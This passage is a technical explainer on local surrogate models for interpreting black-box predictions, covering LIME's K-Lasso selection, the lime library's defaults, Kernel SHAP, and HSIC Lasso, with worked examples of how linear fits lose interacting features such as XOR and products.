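# Linear and kernel surrogates for selecting the features that explain a model's behaviour

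## How a local surrogate is built and how K-Lasso chooses features

Many machine learning models, such as neural networks and large random forests, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model. A local surrogate is a much simpler model, often a linear formula with a handful of terms, that an analyst interprets instead of the complex model. The analyst fits it to the complex model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Researchers call the complex model a black-box model because the method uses only its inputs and outputs. The surrogate provides a local explanation, meaning an account of one prediction or of the model's behaviour near one input. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

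A LIME explanation can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

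A short list of words exposed the fault here only because it contained the right words. If a black-box model relies on two words in combination and the surrogate leaves both out, its explanation of the prediction will be wrong. How the surrogate selects features therefore matters as much as how well it fits.

### One spam comment, step by step

In *LIME*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar works through a small example of finding which words drove a black-box model's prediction. The model is a deep decision tree that classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate from the words in them. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99.

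LIME first recodes the comment as seven on/off features, one for each token. A 1 keeps the token and a 0 removes it, so the original comment is a row of seven ones. This recoding lets people understand the explanation even if the classifier works internally on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), which are hard to interpret.

Next, LIME creates perturbed samples by switching off random sets of tokens, and runs the black-box model on each sample. It also gives each sample a proximity weight, so that texts close to the original count for more in the fit. In Molnar's example, the weight is the share of tokens that remain.

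| Tokens removed | On/off coding | Spam probability | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 1011111 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas, Song | 1001111 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For, channel! | 0111101 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Christmas, my, channel! | 1011001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| For, my, channel! | 0111001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The last step is to fit a weighted linear model that predicts the spam probability from the seven on/off features. The probability is 0.99 in both rows that keep "channel!" and 0.17 in the other three, so the formula 0.17 + 0.82 × (channel!) reproduces all five rows exactly. Molnar's LIME run also gives "channel!" a large positive weight, and it gives "visit" and the smiley a weight of zero.

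Five rows are too few to determine seven coefficients. "Christmas" also happens to be missing from both high-probability rows, so a fit on these rows alone could attribute the high probability to its absence. LIME therefore draws many more samples, by default 5,000 for tables and 1,000 for images, according to the documentation of the Python library, *lime package*. More samples do not help when the output never changes. For "PSY is a good guy", a legitimate comment in the same dataset, every weight is zero because the predicted class stays the same whichever word LIME removes.

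Other kinds of data need other on/off features. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and setting a feature to 0 greys out its patch. Numbers in a table have no natural "off" state, so the library draws new values for each numerical column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and spread. By default it also cuts the column into quartiles, and the feature is 1 when the new value falls in the same quartile as the original. Molnar objects that these draws centre on the average of the training data instead of on the row being explained, and that they ignore correlations between columns, so some of the sampled rows are implausible. The library can centre the draws on the explained row, but this setting is off by default.

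### The objective and the two stages of K-Lasso

Write $f$ for the black-box model, $x$ for the input under explanation, $z$ for a perturbed sample and $z'$ for its on/off coding. The surrogate $g$ is linear, so $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ for some list of weights $w$, usually with a constant added. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

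The first term is the squared error of the surrogate on the perturbed samples, with each sample counted according to its proximity weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the user can set. If $D^2$ is the number of features switched off and $\sigma^2 = 4$, a sample with one feature off has weight 0.78 and a sample with four off has weight 0.37.

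There is no good general rule for choosing the kernel width, and the choice can change the explanation. Molnar shows a model with a single feature for which three widths produce three different local lines, so it is unclear whether the feature's effect at that point is positive, negative or zero. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, also list the choice of sampling proximity as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, along with randomness in the sampling.

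The second term, $\Omega(g)$, limits the surrogate's complexity. For text and images, it is zero when the surrogate has at most $K$ non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, which caps the explanation at $K$ features. Solving the problem exactly then takes a lot of computation, because the best surrogate could use any subset of $K$ features, and a text with 50 distinct words has almost 16 million subsets of six words.

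Ribeiro and colleagues get around this with a two-stage approximation that they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \pi_i\,(y_i - w \cdot z'_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the black-box output on sample $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that sample's proximity weight. With a large enough $\lambda$, every weight is exactly zero. As $\lambda$ falls, features enter the model, usually one at a time, and the resulting sequence of models is the Lasso path. K-Lasso follows the path until $K$ features have non-zero weights. It then discards the Lasso's weights and fits ordinary least squares on those $K$ features alone.

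K-Lasso needs the second stage because the Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of the features it selects. Suppose three uncorrelated features on a common scale have least-squares weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. In this simple case, the Lasso moves each weight towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. At $\lambda = 0.5$, only the strongest feature keeps a nonzero weight, of 0.3. At $\lambda = 0.2$, two features do, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1. This completes the selection for $K = 2$, but the stronger feature now looks six times as important as the weaker one. The least-squares refit restores their weights to 0.8 and 0.3.

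The refit cannot bring back a feature that the first stage left out. The first stage ranks features by what they add to a linear fit, so it can drop features that matter only in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the black-box model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They also point out that on/off features restrict what any surrogate can express. For example, a list of superpixels cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the classifier responds to the colour of the whole image.

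### What the lime library runs by default

K-Lasso is the selection step in the original paper, but the paper's own software, the *lime* package, runs it only if the user selects it. The package's documentation lists five settings for feature selection.

| Setting | How it picks the K features |
|---|---|
| `auto` (default) | Uses `forward_selection` when K is 6 or less, and `highest_weights` otherwise |
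| `forward_selection` | Starts from nothing and keeps adding the feature that most improves a linear fit |
| `highest_weights` | Fits one linear model on all features and keeps those with the largest absolute weight times original value |
| `lasso_path` | Follows the Lasso path, as in the first stage of K-Lasso |
| `none` | Keeps every feature and ignores K |

For tables the default K is 10, so a user who changes nothing gets `highest_weights`. When the original input is a row of ones, this method keeps the largest weights. The library's final fit also differs from the paper's, using ridge regression by default instead of ordinary least squares. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, which shrinks them without setting any to zero. The R version's manual, *Package {lime}*, describes an identical "auto" option, which the function reference on tidymodels shows as the default.

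A study that ran LIME with default settings has probably not tested K-Lasso. The choice of selection rule may matter less for capturing interactions than it seems, since every rule in the table that selects features uses a linear fit. Forward selection, for example, tries each remaining feature alongside the ones already chosen, but it scores the result with a linear model that has no interaction term.

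### Main effects, interactions and pure interactions

In this example, two on/off features, A and B, are each on half the time, independently of each other. The table gives the outputs of three possible black-box models.

| A | B | Additive | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The main effect of a feature is the change in average output when that feature changes and the others vary as sampled. In the additive model, the output averages 0.7 with A on and 0.2 with A off, so A has a main effect of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.2 for B. In the AND model, both main effects are 0.5. In the XOR model, where the output is 1 when exactly one feature is on, both are zero.

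An interaction is the part of the output that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce. With two on/off features, you can test for one by adding the outputs of the first and last rows and subtracting the two in between. The additive model gives 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0, so it has no interaction. AND gives 1 and XOR gives −2, so both have one.

AND and XOR both contain an interaction, but they affect feature selection very differently. In the AND model, each feature has a main effect, so a linear method can pick up both features even though it misdescribes how they combine. XOR of two fair coins is a pure interaction, meaning that neither feature alone carries any information about the output. Whether an interaction is pure depends on the sampling as well as the model. If B were on 90% of the time, switching A on would usually turn the output from 1 to 0, and A would have a main effect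 of −0.8.

Real text classifiers are sometimes close to additive near a given input. In an April 2016 blog post, also titled *LIME*, Ribeiro explains a random forest's prediction on a newsgroup post, which the forest classified as atheism with probability 0.57. The surrogate gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If the two words do not interact, removing both should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's output after the removal was close to that. This is a single example, but anyone can run the same check on a pair of features they suspect of interacting.

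### Three meanings of "kernel"

In the sense that matters for nonlinear surrogates, a kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The Gram matrix collects the scores for every pair of points in a dataset. For the three points 0, 1 and 3 it is:

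| | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| **1** | 0.61 | 1 | 0.14 |
| **3** | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 |

Suppose the outputs at these points are 0, 1 and 0. No straight line passes through all three. A kernel method instead predicts with a weighted sum of similarities, $g(x) = \alpha_1 k(0,x) + \alpha_2 k(1,x) + \alpha_3 k(3,x)$. With weights of −0.98, 1.62 and −0.21, this sum matches all three outputs up to rounding. Finding the weights is still a linear problem, with the Gram matrix in place of the data table, but the resulting function of $x$ is curved.

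The choice of features in the similarity score also matters. A feature-wise kernel compares points on one feature at a time, while a joint kernel compares them on several features together. In the XOR table, a kernel on A alone scores the first and third rows as identical, although their outputs differ. A joint kernel on A and B distinguishes them.

The "kernel" in LIME is the formula $\pi_x$ for the proximity weights. It sets how much each sample counts when the surrogate is fitted, but the surrogate is still linear. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its descendants, lists a variant called Kernel-LIME. Its only change is to tune this proximity kernel automatically, so its surrogate is also linear.

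Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, is also a linear surrogate on on/off features. Its aim is to compute Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when the feature joins those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the features could join. In the AND model, A adds nothing if it joins before B and adds 1 if it joins after, so its value is 0.5. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives exactly these values when a sample with $s$ of $M$ features on has the weight

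$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

and when the surrogate matches the black-box model exactly with all features on and with all features off. With four features, a sample with one or three features on has weight 0.25 and a sample with two on has weight 0.125. The "kernel" in the name is this weighting formula.

The alternative to a linear surrogate is a method that uses similarity scores to model nonlinear relations, such as HSIC Lasso, which selects features by a kernel measure of dependence. Neither LIME's proximity kernel nor Kernel SHAP is such a method.

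### Scoring a selection

In some experiments, the features that determine the output are known, either because the researchers built the output from features they chose or because the black-box model is simple enough to read. These are called the true features here. Precision ($P$) is the share of selected features that are true features, and recall ($R$) is the share of true features that are selected. The F-measure combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. A method that selects five features and finds three of the four true ones has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F-measure of 0.67.

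Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two datasets of product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. They then used each explanation method to pick ten words and measured its recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that the method found. LIME's recall was more than 90% for both kinds of classifier on both datasets. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

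The result for trees is encouraging because a path through a decision tree combines conditions and so involves interactions. However, these interactions are probably closer to AND than to XOR, so they leave main effects that a linear fit can find. The test also provides little information about false positives. When a classifier used fewer than ten words for a review, a list of ten had to include words it didn't use, which lowers precision but not recall.

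For most real black-box models, nobody knows the true features, so researchers instead measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box outputs on the samples tested. The usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average output. The lime library reports it with every explanation. On the four rows of the table above, the best linear surrogate reaches an R-squared of 1 for the additive model, 0.67 for AND and 0 for XOR. A low score indicates that a linear explanation has missed something, but it does not identify the missing features.

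### LIME variants in current use

Knab and colleagues counted more than 21,000 citations of the original LIME paper by January 2025. They sort nearly fifty LIME variants by the step each one changes and the problem it addresses. The problems are low fidelity, samples that do not represent the input's neighbourhood, explanations that change from run to run, explanations that are hard to read, and long computing times.

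Most LIME variants keep a linear surrogate and change the features, the sampling or the weights, but roughly a dozen replace the linear surrogate. QLIME fits a quadratic model, BMB-LIME uses regression splines (curves built from straight pieces), and Sig-LIME and LIMEtree use trees. GraphLIME, which explains models that work on networks of linked items, uses HSIC Lasso.

Many such replacements exist, but the evidence for them is limited. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the techniques in their survey, and many of the papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. A gain over standard LIME may come from better sampling or a better proximity width as easily as from a nonlinear surrogate, so the most informative experiments hold the samples fixed and change only how features are selected.

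## When a linear fit loses interacting features

A linear selection rule ranks features by their slopes in a linear fit, or by a similar quantity. For small interactions, exact formulas for these slopes show that the same interaction can get a large slope or a slope of zero, depending on how the explainer draws and weights its samples.

### AND, OR and XOR by hand

Let A and B be two on/off features that are both on in the input being explained. In each perturbed sample, each feature stays on with probability $p$, independently of the other. Because the features are independent, the least-squares slope on A is its main effect.

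In the AND model, the output averages $p$ with A on, because B is also on with probability $p$, and is always 0 with A off, so the slope for A is $p$. In the OR model, the output is always 1 with A on and averages $p$ with A off, so the slope is $1-p$. In the XOR model, the output averages $1-p$ with A on and $p$ with A off, so the slope is $1-2p$. By symmetry, B has the same slope as A in each model.

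The part that a linear fit leaves out is the same in all three models. AND is the product $AB$, and

$$AB = pA + pB - p^2 + (A-p)(B-p)$$

The last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with both A and B, so a linear fit cannot capture it. OR equals $A+B-AB$ and XOR equals $A+B-2AB$, so they contain the same term multiplied by −1 and −2, respectively.

The table gives the slope on each feature, with the R-squared of the linear fit in brackets.

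| $p$ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 (0.67) | 0.50 (0.67) | 0 (0) |
| 0.75 | 0.75 (0.86) | 0.25 (0.40) | −0.50 (0.40) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 (0.97) | 0.05 (0.10) | −0.90 (0.90) |

A linear method would select both AND features at any of these settings, but the resulting surrogate is misleading about their combined effect. At $p = 0.95$ the surrogate is $0.95A + 0.95B - 0.90$, with an R-squared of 0.97. Removing either feature takes the true output from 1 to 0, and then removing the other changes nothing, but the surrogate predicts that removing both lowers the output by 1.9.

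When two features are joined by OR, a linear fit gives them less weight as the samples get closer to the input. Suppose either of two words is enough for a spam filter to flag a comment. Removing one word has no effect while the other remains, and if each word is kept with probability $p = 0.95$, only about 12 samples in 5,000 lack both. The fit gives each word a slope of 0.05, so a short explanation could easily leave out the two words that decide the prediction.

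XOR, by contrast, is invisible to a linear fit when each feature is on half the time, but easy to find near the input, where removing either feature changes the output. For parity, the XOR of $k$ features, the slope is $(1-2p)^{k-1}$ up to sign, where $p$ is the probability that each feature is on, so larger groups are harder to find.

Weighting samples by proximity has the same effect as changing $p$. If switching off a feature multiplies a sample's weight by $r$, the weighted fit matches an unweighted one in which each feature stays on with probability $p/(p+(1-p)r)$. This lets us place LIME's default settings in the table.

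For images, LIME's default settings are close to the worst case for XOR. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the image version of LIME, which keeps each patch with probability 1/2. With 100 patches, the default weights raise the effective $p$ only to about 0.51. An XOR of two patches then has a slope of about −0.02, which is smaller than the sampling noise from 1,000 images.

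An AND can also disappear from a linear fit if it involves enough features. Garreau and Mardaoui used a handwritten digit to test a detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a chosen shape is bright. When the shape was spread over $k$ patches, each patch got a weight of roughly $1/2^{k-1}$, as their theory predicts. For ten patches that weight is 0.002, and on average only one image in 1,024 keeps all ten.

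For tabular data, the default $p$ is below one half, because a new value has only a one-in-four chance of falling in the original value's quartile. With ten columns, the default weights raise the effective $p$ to only 0.27. If the output is the XOR of two such features, the linear fit gives each a slope of about +0.47. A linear rule would select both, but with the wrong sign for the row being explained, where the output is 0 and moving either value out of its quartile raises the output to 1.

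### A product of two numerical features

With raw numerical values, a linear fit loses interactions gradually. Suppose the black-box model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and the point under explanation is $(a,b)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $b$, meaning that a small increase in $x_1$ changes the output by $b$ times as much. Let the samples come from a standard normal distribution, with the proximity weight

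$$\pi(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_1-a)^2+(x_2-b)^2}{2v^2}\right)$$

A normal density multiplied by a Gaussian weight is another normal density, up to a constant. After weighting, $x_1$ has mean $a/(1+v^2)$, $x_2$ has mean $b/(1+v^2)$, and the two are still independent. The slope on $x_1$ is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1x_2,\,x_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)} = \mathrm{E}[x_2] = \frac{b}{1+v^2}$$

The surrogate recovers only a fraction $1/(1+v^2)$ of the gradient. The documentation of the *lime package* gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The code in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the library's module for tables, uses the same default. It computes each weight as the square root of $\exp(-D^2/\text{width}^2)$, so the width is $v$ in the formula above. It also standardises raw numerical columns before measuring distances, so the calculation applies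 directly when a user turns off binning.

| Columns | Default width $v$ | Share of the gradient that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 47% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 15% |
| 50 | 5.30 | 3% |

Linear terms do not shrink in this way. Suppose a ten-column model is $x_1x_2 + 0.2x_3$ and the point has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The surrogate gives $x_3$ its correct slope of 0.2 but gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ slopes of 0.15. It therefore ranks $x_3$ first, although a small change in $x_1$ or $x_2$ has five times the effect of the same change in $x_3$ at that point. With 5,000 samples, a slope of 0.15 is well above the sampling noise, so the pair is left out only if enough other features outrank it.

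A narrower width preserves more of the gradient but reduces the effective sample size. At $v = 0.5$, the slope retains 80% of the gradient, but with ten columns, 5,000 samples weighted this way carry about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones. This is the best case, where the explained row is at the centre of the data. The library's option to centre the samples on the explained row works better for this model. The weighted mean of $x_2$ is then $b$ at any width, so the slope equals the gradient.

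Neither remedy helps when $b$ is 0. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is then zero, even though $x_1$ determines how much $x_2$ matters.

### Shapley values of XOR

Kernel SHAP uses different weights from LIME, but it can also give zero to both features of an interaction. One example is XOR at the input (1,1) with the baseline (0,0). Each feature has the value 0 until it joins the coalition, and the two features can join in either order.

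| Order of joining | Output at each step | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| B, then A | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Two of the axioms in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lead to the same answer. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, which is zero here. Symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal values, so both values must be zero. Shapley values also do not distinguish AND from OR, because with the same input and baseline each feature gets 0.5 under both functions.

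The zeros are correct for the baseline (0,0), because they divide up the difference between the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0), which is zero. Against the baseline (1,0), A gets 0 and B gets −1. If absent features are instead set by fair coin flips, each feature gets −0.25. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates the same dependence on the baseline with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. When two features have value only together, the method splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0,0) but gives it all to the second feature if the baseline is (1,0).

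Averaging over many baselines can still miss a relevant feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every even number of features from four up, there is a Boolean function and an input for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In one construction, a feature switches between two copies of the same function, each with its own inputs, and this feature has a Shapley value of zero even though it is relevant.

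Shapley values handle products better than a linear fit does, at least for selection. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), if a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average zero, every feature gets a Shapley value of $f(x)/d$. For $x_1x_2$ at (10, 0.1), both features get 0.5, so a ranking would include both. However, the equal split does not reflect that the output is a hundred times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$ at that point.

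The result also depends on which quantity the Shapley formula divides among the features. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) replaces the model's output with a measure of how strongly a group of features is jointly associated with the label. When the label is the XOR of two fair coins and the measure is distance correlation, each feature gets 0.265. In the same example, the importance scores from XGBoost, a library for boosted decision trees, assigned all the importance to one feature or the other.

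### What LIME's weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) published the first theoretical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a linear black-box model on tabular data with binned features and proved that, with enough samples, LIME's weight for each feature settles near a fixed value proportional to the model's gradient for that feature. In this setting, features that the model does not use therefore get a weight near zero.

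However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ on tabular data with eight other columns that the model did not use. The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two gradients are equally large. When they reduced the proximity width from 1 to 0.53, the weight on $x_2$ vanished.

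This happens because the weight on a binned feature depends on the difference between samples inside the explained row's bin and samples outside it. As the width grows, the weighted centre of the samples slides from the explained value $\xi$ towards the data mean $\mu$. If it passes the midpoint of the bin on the way, the averages inside and outside are equal at that width, and a linear feature gets a weight of zero. For a bin from $q_-$ to $q_+$ and data with variance $\sigma^2$, the critical width satisfies

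$$v^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi - q_- - q_+}{q_- + q_+ - 2\mu}$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive. For example, the third quartile bin of standard normal data runs from 0 to 0.67. If the explained value is 0.5, the feature disappears at a width of 0.70. No interaction is involved, so a linear surrogate can lose a feature even when the black-box model is itself linear.

These results assume weights based on the actual distance between points, whereas the library's default weights count how many values have left their bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, extended the theory to the default weights and to any bounded model. When the width is large, the weight on feature $j$ approaches

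$$\mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j \text{ in the row's bin}] - \mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j \text{ outside it}]$$

This is the main effect of being in the bin, whatever the black-box model. Consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two columns is above its median. Knowing which quartile one column is in gives no information about the output, so both weights are zero in this limit. With ten columns and the default width in the code, they are about −0.015. (Garreau and von Luxburg state the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ columns, which is slightly wider than the code's $0.75\sqrt{d}$.)

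With the default weights, the proximity width no longer affects the feature weights for a linear model, but the number of bins does. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model of ten features, each uniform between −10 and 10, and explained a point near the centre. With the default four bins, the feature weights were clearly non-zero. With five bins, all ten were close to zero because the middle bin's average, 0, is the same as that of the other four bins combined (−8, −4, 4 and 8).

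Binning can also make LIME give weight to features that have no local effect. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function that is flat except for one bump. At points far from the bump, the tree's output doesn't change, but LIME still gave the first feature a large weight because those points shared a bin with the bump along that feature.

Both analyses leave out feature selection, but their results also apply to the library's `highest_weights` rule, which ranks features by weights of this kind. Garreau and von Luxburg expect that a penalty on the weights, such as the Lasso's, would make a feature even more likely to vanish.

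### When linear slopes find the right features

Linear selection often works well on models that contain interactions. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, trained a decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written parts of a twelfth-century Bible. They used LIME on the raw feature values to explain one prediction. The tree's rules for the predicted copyist combined six of the ten features with ANDs and ORs. LIME ranked those six highest, even though its linear fit had an R-squared of only 0.13.

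When the test was repeated with three randomly chosen features replaced by an out-of-range value, the R-squared rose to 0.39, but the explanation got worse. R-squared is therefore not a reliable measure of how good the selection is.

Linear selection also has theoretical support. A single-index model computes one weighted sum of the features, $t = w \cdot x$, and passes it through a link function $h$ to output $h(t)$. Logistic regression has this form, as does any rule that compares a weighted score with a threshold. If the features are Gaussian, ordinary least squares recovers $w$ up to a constant factor. *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors* (Thrampoulidis and Rawat, 2017) traces this result to David Brillinger's work in 1982.

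The proof is short. Assume that the features are independent standard normal variables and that $w$ has length 1. Write feature $x_j$ as $w_j t$ plus a remainder. For Gaussian features the remainder is independent of $t$, and so of the output, which leaves

$$\mathrm{E}[x_j\,h(t)] = w_j\,\mathrm{E}[t\,h(t)] = \mu\,w_j$$

Each slope is the feature's true weight times the same constant $\mu$, and features the model doesn't use get a slope of zero. For example, if the output is +1 when $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ is positive and −1 otherwise, then $\mu = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the slopes are 0.64 and 0.48. The slopes have the same ratio as the true weights even though the two features interact.

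Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, extended the result to the Lasso. If only $s$ of $n$ features matter, the number of samples needed grows roughly as $s\log(n/s)$, so the Lasso can find a few relevant features among thousands without thousands of samples. Their "K-Lasso" is a Lasso whose weights must lie in a set $K$, and is unrelated to LIME's selection step of the same name.

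The guarantee fails when $\mu$ is zero. Thrampoulidis and Rawat point out that $\mu$ is zero for every even link function, such as $t^2$ or $|t|$, for which $t$ and $-t$ give the same output. It is also zero for some odd functions, such as $t^3 - 3t$, where $\mu = 3 - 3 = 0$. The product $x_1x_2$ is a related case. Its slopes vanish at the centre of the data because it equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, a difference of two even functions.

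Thrampoulidis and Rawat propose fitting the quadratic part of the link function instead of the linear part. Their method estimates a coefficient for every pair of features, and the number of samples required for their guarantee grows as $s^2\log(n/s)$. With ten relevant features, that is about ten times as many as for the Lasso, ignoring constants.

On/off features are not Gaussian, so the theory only partly supports LIME. *The Mismatch Principle* (2018) notes that the Lasso does not reliably converge to the right direction when inputs are non-Gaussian. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let the output be $(2x_1+x_2)^3$. The true weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, but the least-squares slopes are 14 and 13. A linear rule would still select both features, but it would rank them as almost equally important.

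How far this extends to other nonlinear models is unclear. In *LCEN*, Seber and Braatz (2024) cite one study claiming that the Lasso, given thousands of samples, selects features consistently in nonlinear settings, and another disputing this.

### Data conditions that make the loss serious

Balanced sampling is most harmful when a feature's effect changes sign depending on another feature. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 1 if a review contains "good" without "not", −1 if it contains both words, and 0 if it lacks "good". If each word stays in half the samples, "good" raises the output by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, so its slope is zero, while "not" has a slope of −1. The surrogate reaches an R-squared of 0.5 with "not" alone, so a reader can't tell from the score that it has missed "good", the word carrying the sentiment.

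Symmetric curves cancel in a similar way, even with only one feature. The fitted slope for $x^2$ is zero when the samples centre on 0. With Gaussian weights around a point $a$, the slope is $2a/(1+v^2)$, so a wide neighbourhood removes the same share of the gradient as it does for a product. Binning helps with these curves. If $x$ is uniform between −10 and 10, LIME's default quartiles give $x^2$ a weight of about −33 in the two inner bins and +33 in the two outer ones, before proximity weighting. The same binning doesn't help with the model that compares two columns with their medians, because that model has no main effect.

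A linear fit can miss redundant features because it gives each one too little weight. When any one of $k$ features is enough to produce the output, each has a slope of $(1-p)^{k-1}$. With five synonyms and balanced sampling, that is only 0.06 per word. Sampling closer to the input helps a linear fit detect an XOR, but it makes these slopes even smaller.

Correlation between features matters less for LIME than for surrogates fitted to real data, because LIME samples features without regard to their correlation. On real data, the Lasso tends to keep only one of two correlated features, as Seber and Braatz note. If the dropped feature interacts with a third, the explanation is missing one of the two interacting features. Correlation also doesn't help a linear fit detect XOR. If two fair coins match 80% of the time, their XOR averages 0.2 whatever value either coin takes, so both slopes are still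 zero.

When $K$ is small, a linear rule can omit features that matter through an interaction, because their individual slopes are small. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output when three particular words all appear, and adds 0.3 for each of three other words. With balanced sampling, each word in the trio has a slope of 0.25, so a linear rule with $K = 3$ selects the other three words. But removing any word of the trio from the original text lowers the output by 1, while removing any selected word lowers it by only 0.3. Raising $K$ to 6 would include the trio. A larger $K$ would not reliably include the features of an XOR under balanced sampling, because their slopes are no larger than those of features the model never uses.

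## HSIC Lasso and its use as a local explainer in GraphLIME

A linear fit gives a feature a slope of zero when its positive and negative effects cancel, as happens with $x^2$ when the data are symmetric about zero. HSIC Lasso replaces the slope with a kernel measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and keeps the Lasso penalty, which keeps the list of features short. It finds curved effects and some interactions that a linear fit misses. However, it scores the output against one feature at a time, so it cannot find features that affect the output only in combination.

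### HSIC from centred Gram matrices

HSIC measures whether samples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. Let $k$ be a kernel on $X$, let $l$ be a kernel on $Y$, and let $(X',Y')$ be a second, independent draw of the pair. Freidling, Poignard and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Selection Inference with HSIC-Lasso*, give the definition as

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \mathrm{E}[k(X,X')\,l(Y,Y')] + \mathrm{E}[k(X,X')]\,\mathrm{E}[l(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{E}_{X'}[k(X,X')]\;\mathrm{E}_{Y'}[l(Y,Y')]\big]$$

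With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero if the two variables are independent and positive otherwise. Correlation, by contrast, can be zero even when the variables depend on each other.

The estimate of HSIC from $n$ samples uses the Gram matrix $K$ of one variable and the Gram matrix $L$ of the other. Subtracting each matrix's row and column means and adding back its overall mean gives the centred matrices $\bar K$ and $\bar L$. The estimate is $\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar L)$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Some versions also divide by $n^2$, which doesn't change any ranking.

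For example, suppose that $x$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and that $y = x^2$. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ is zero. With Gaussian kernels of width 1, the centred Gram matrices are

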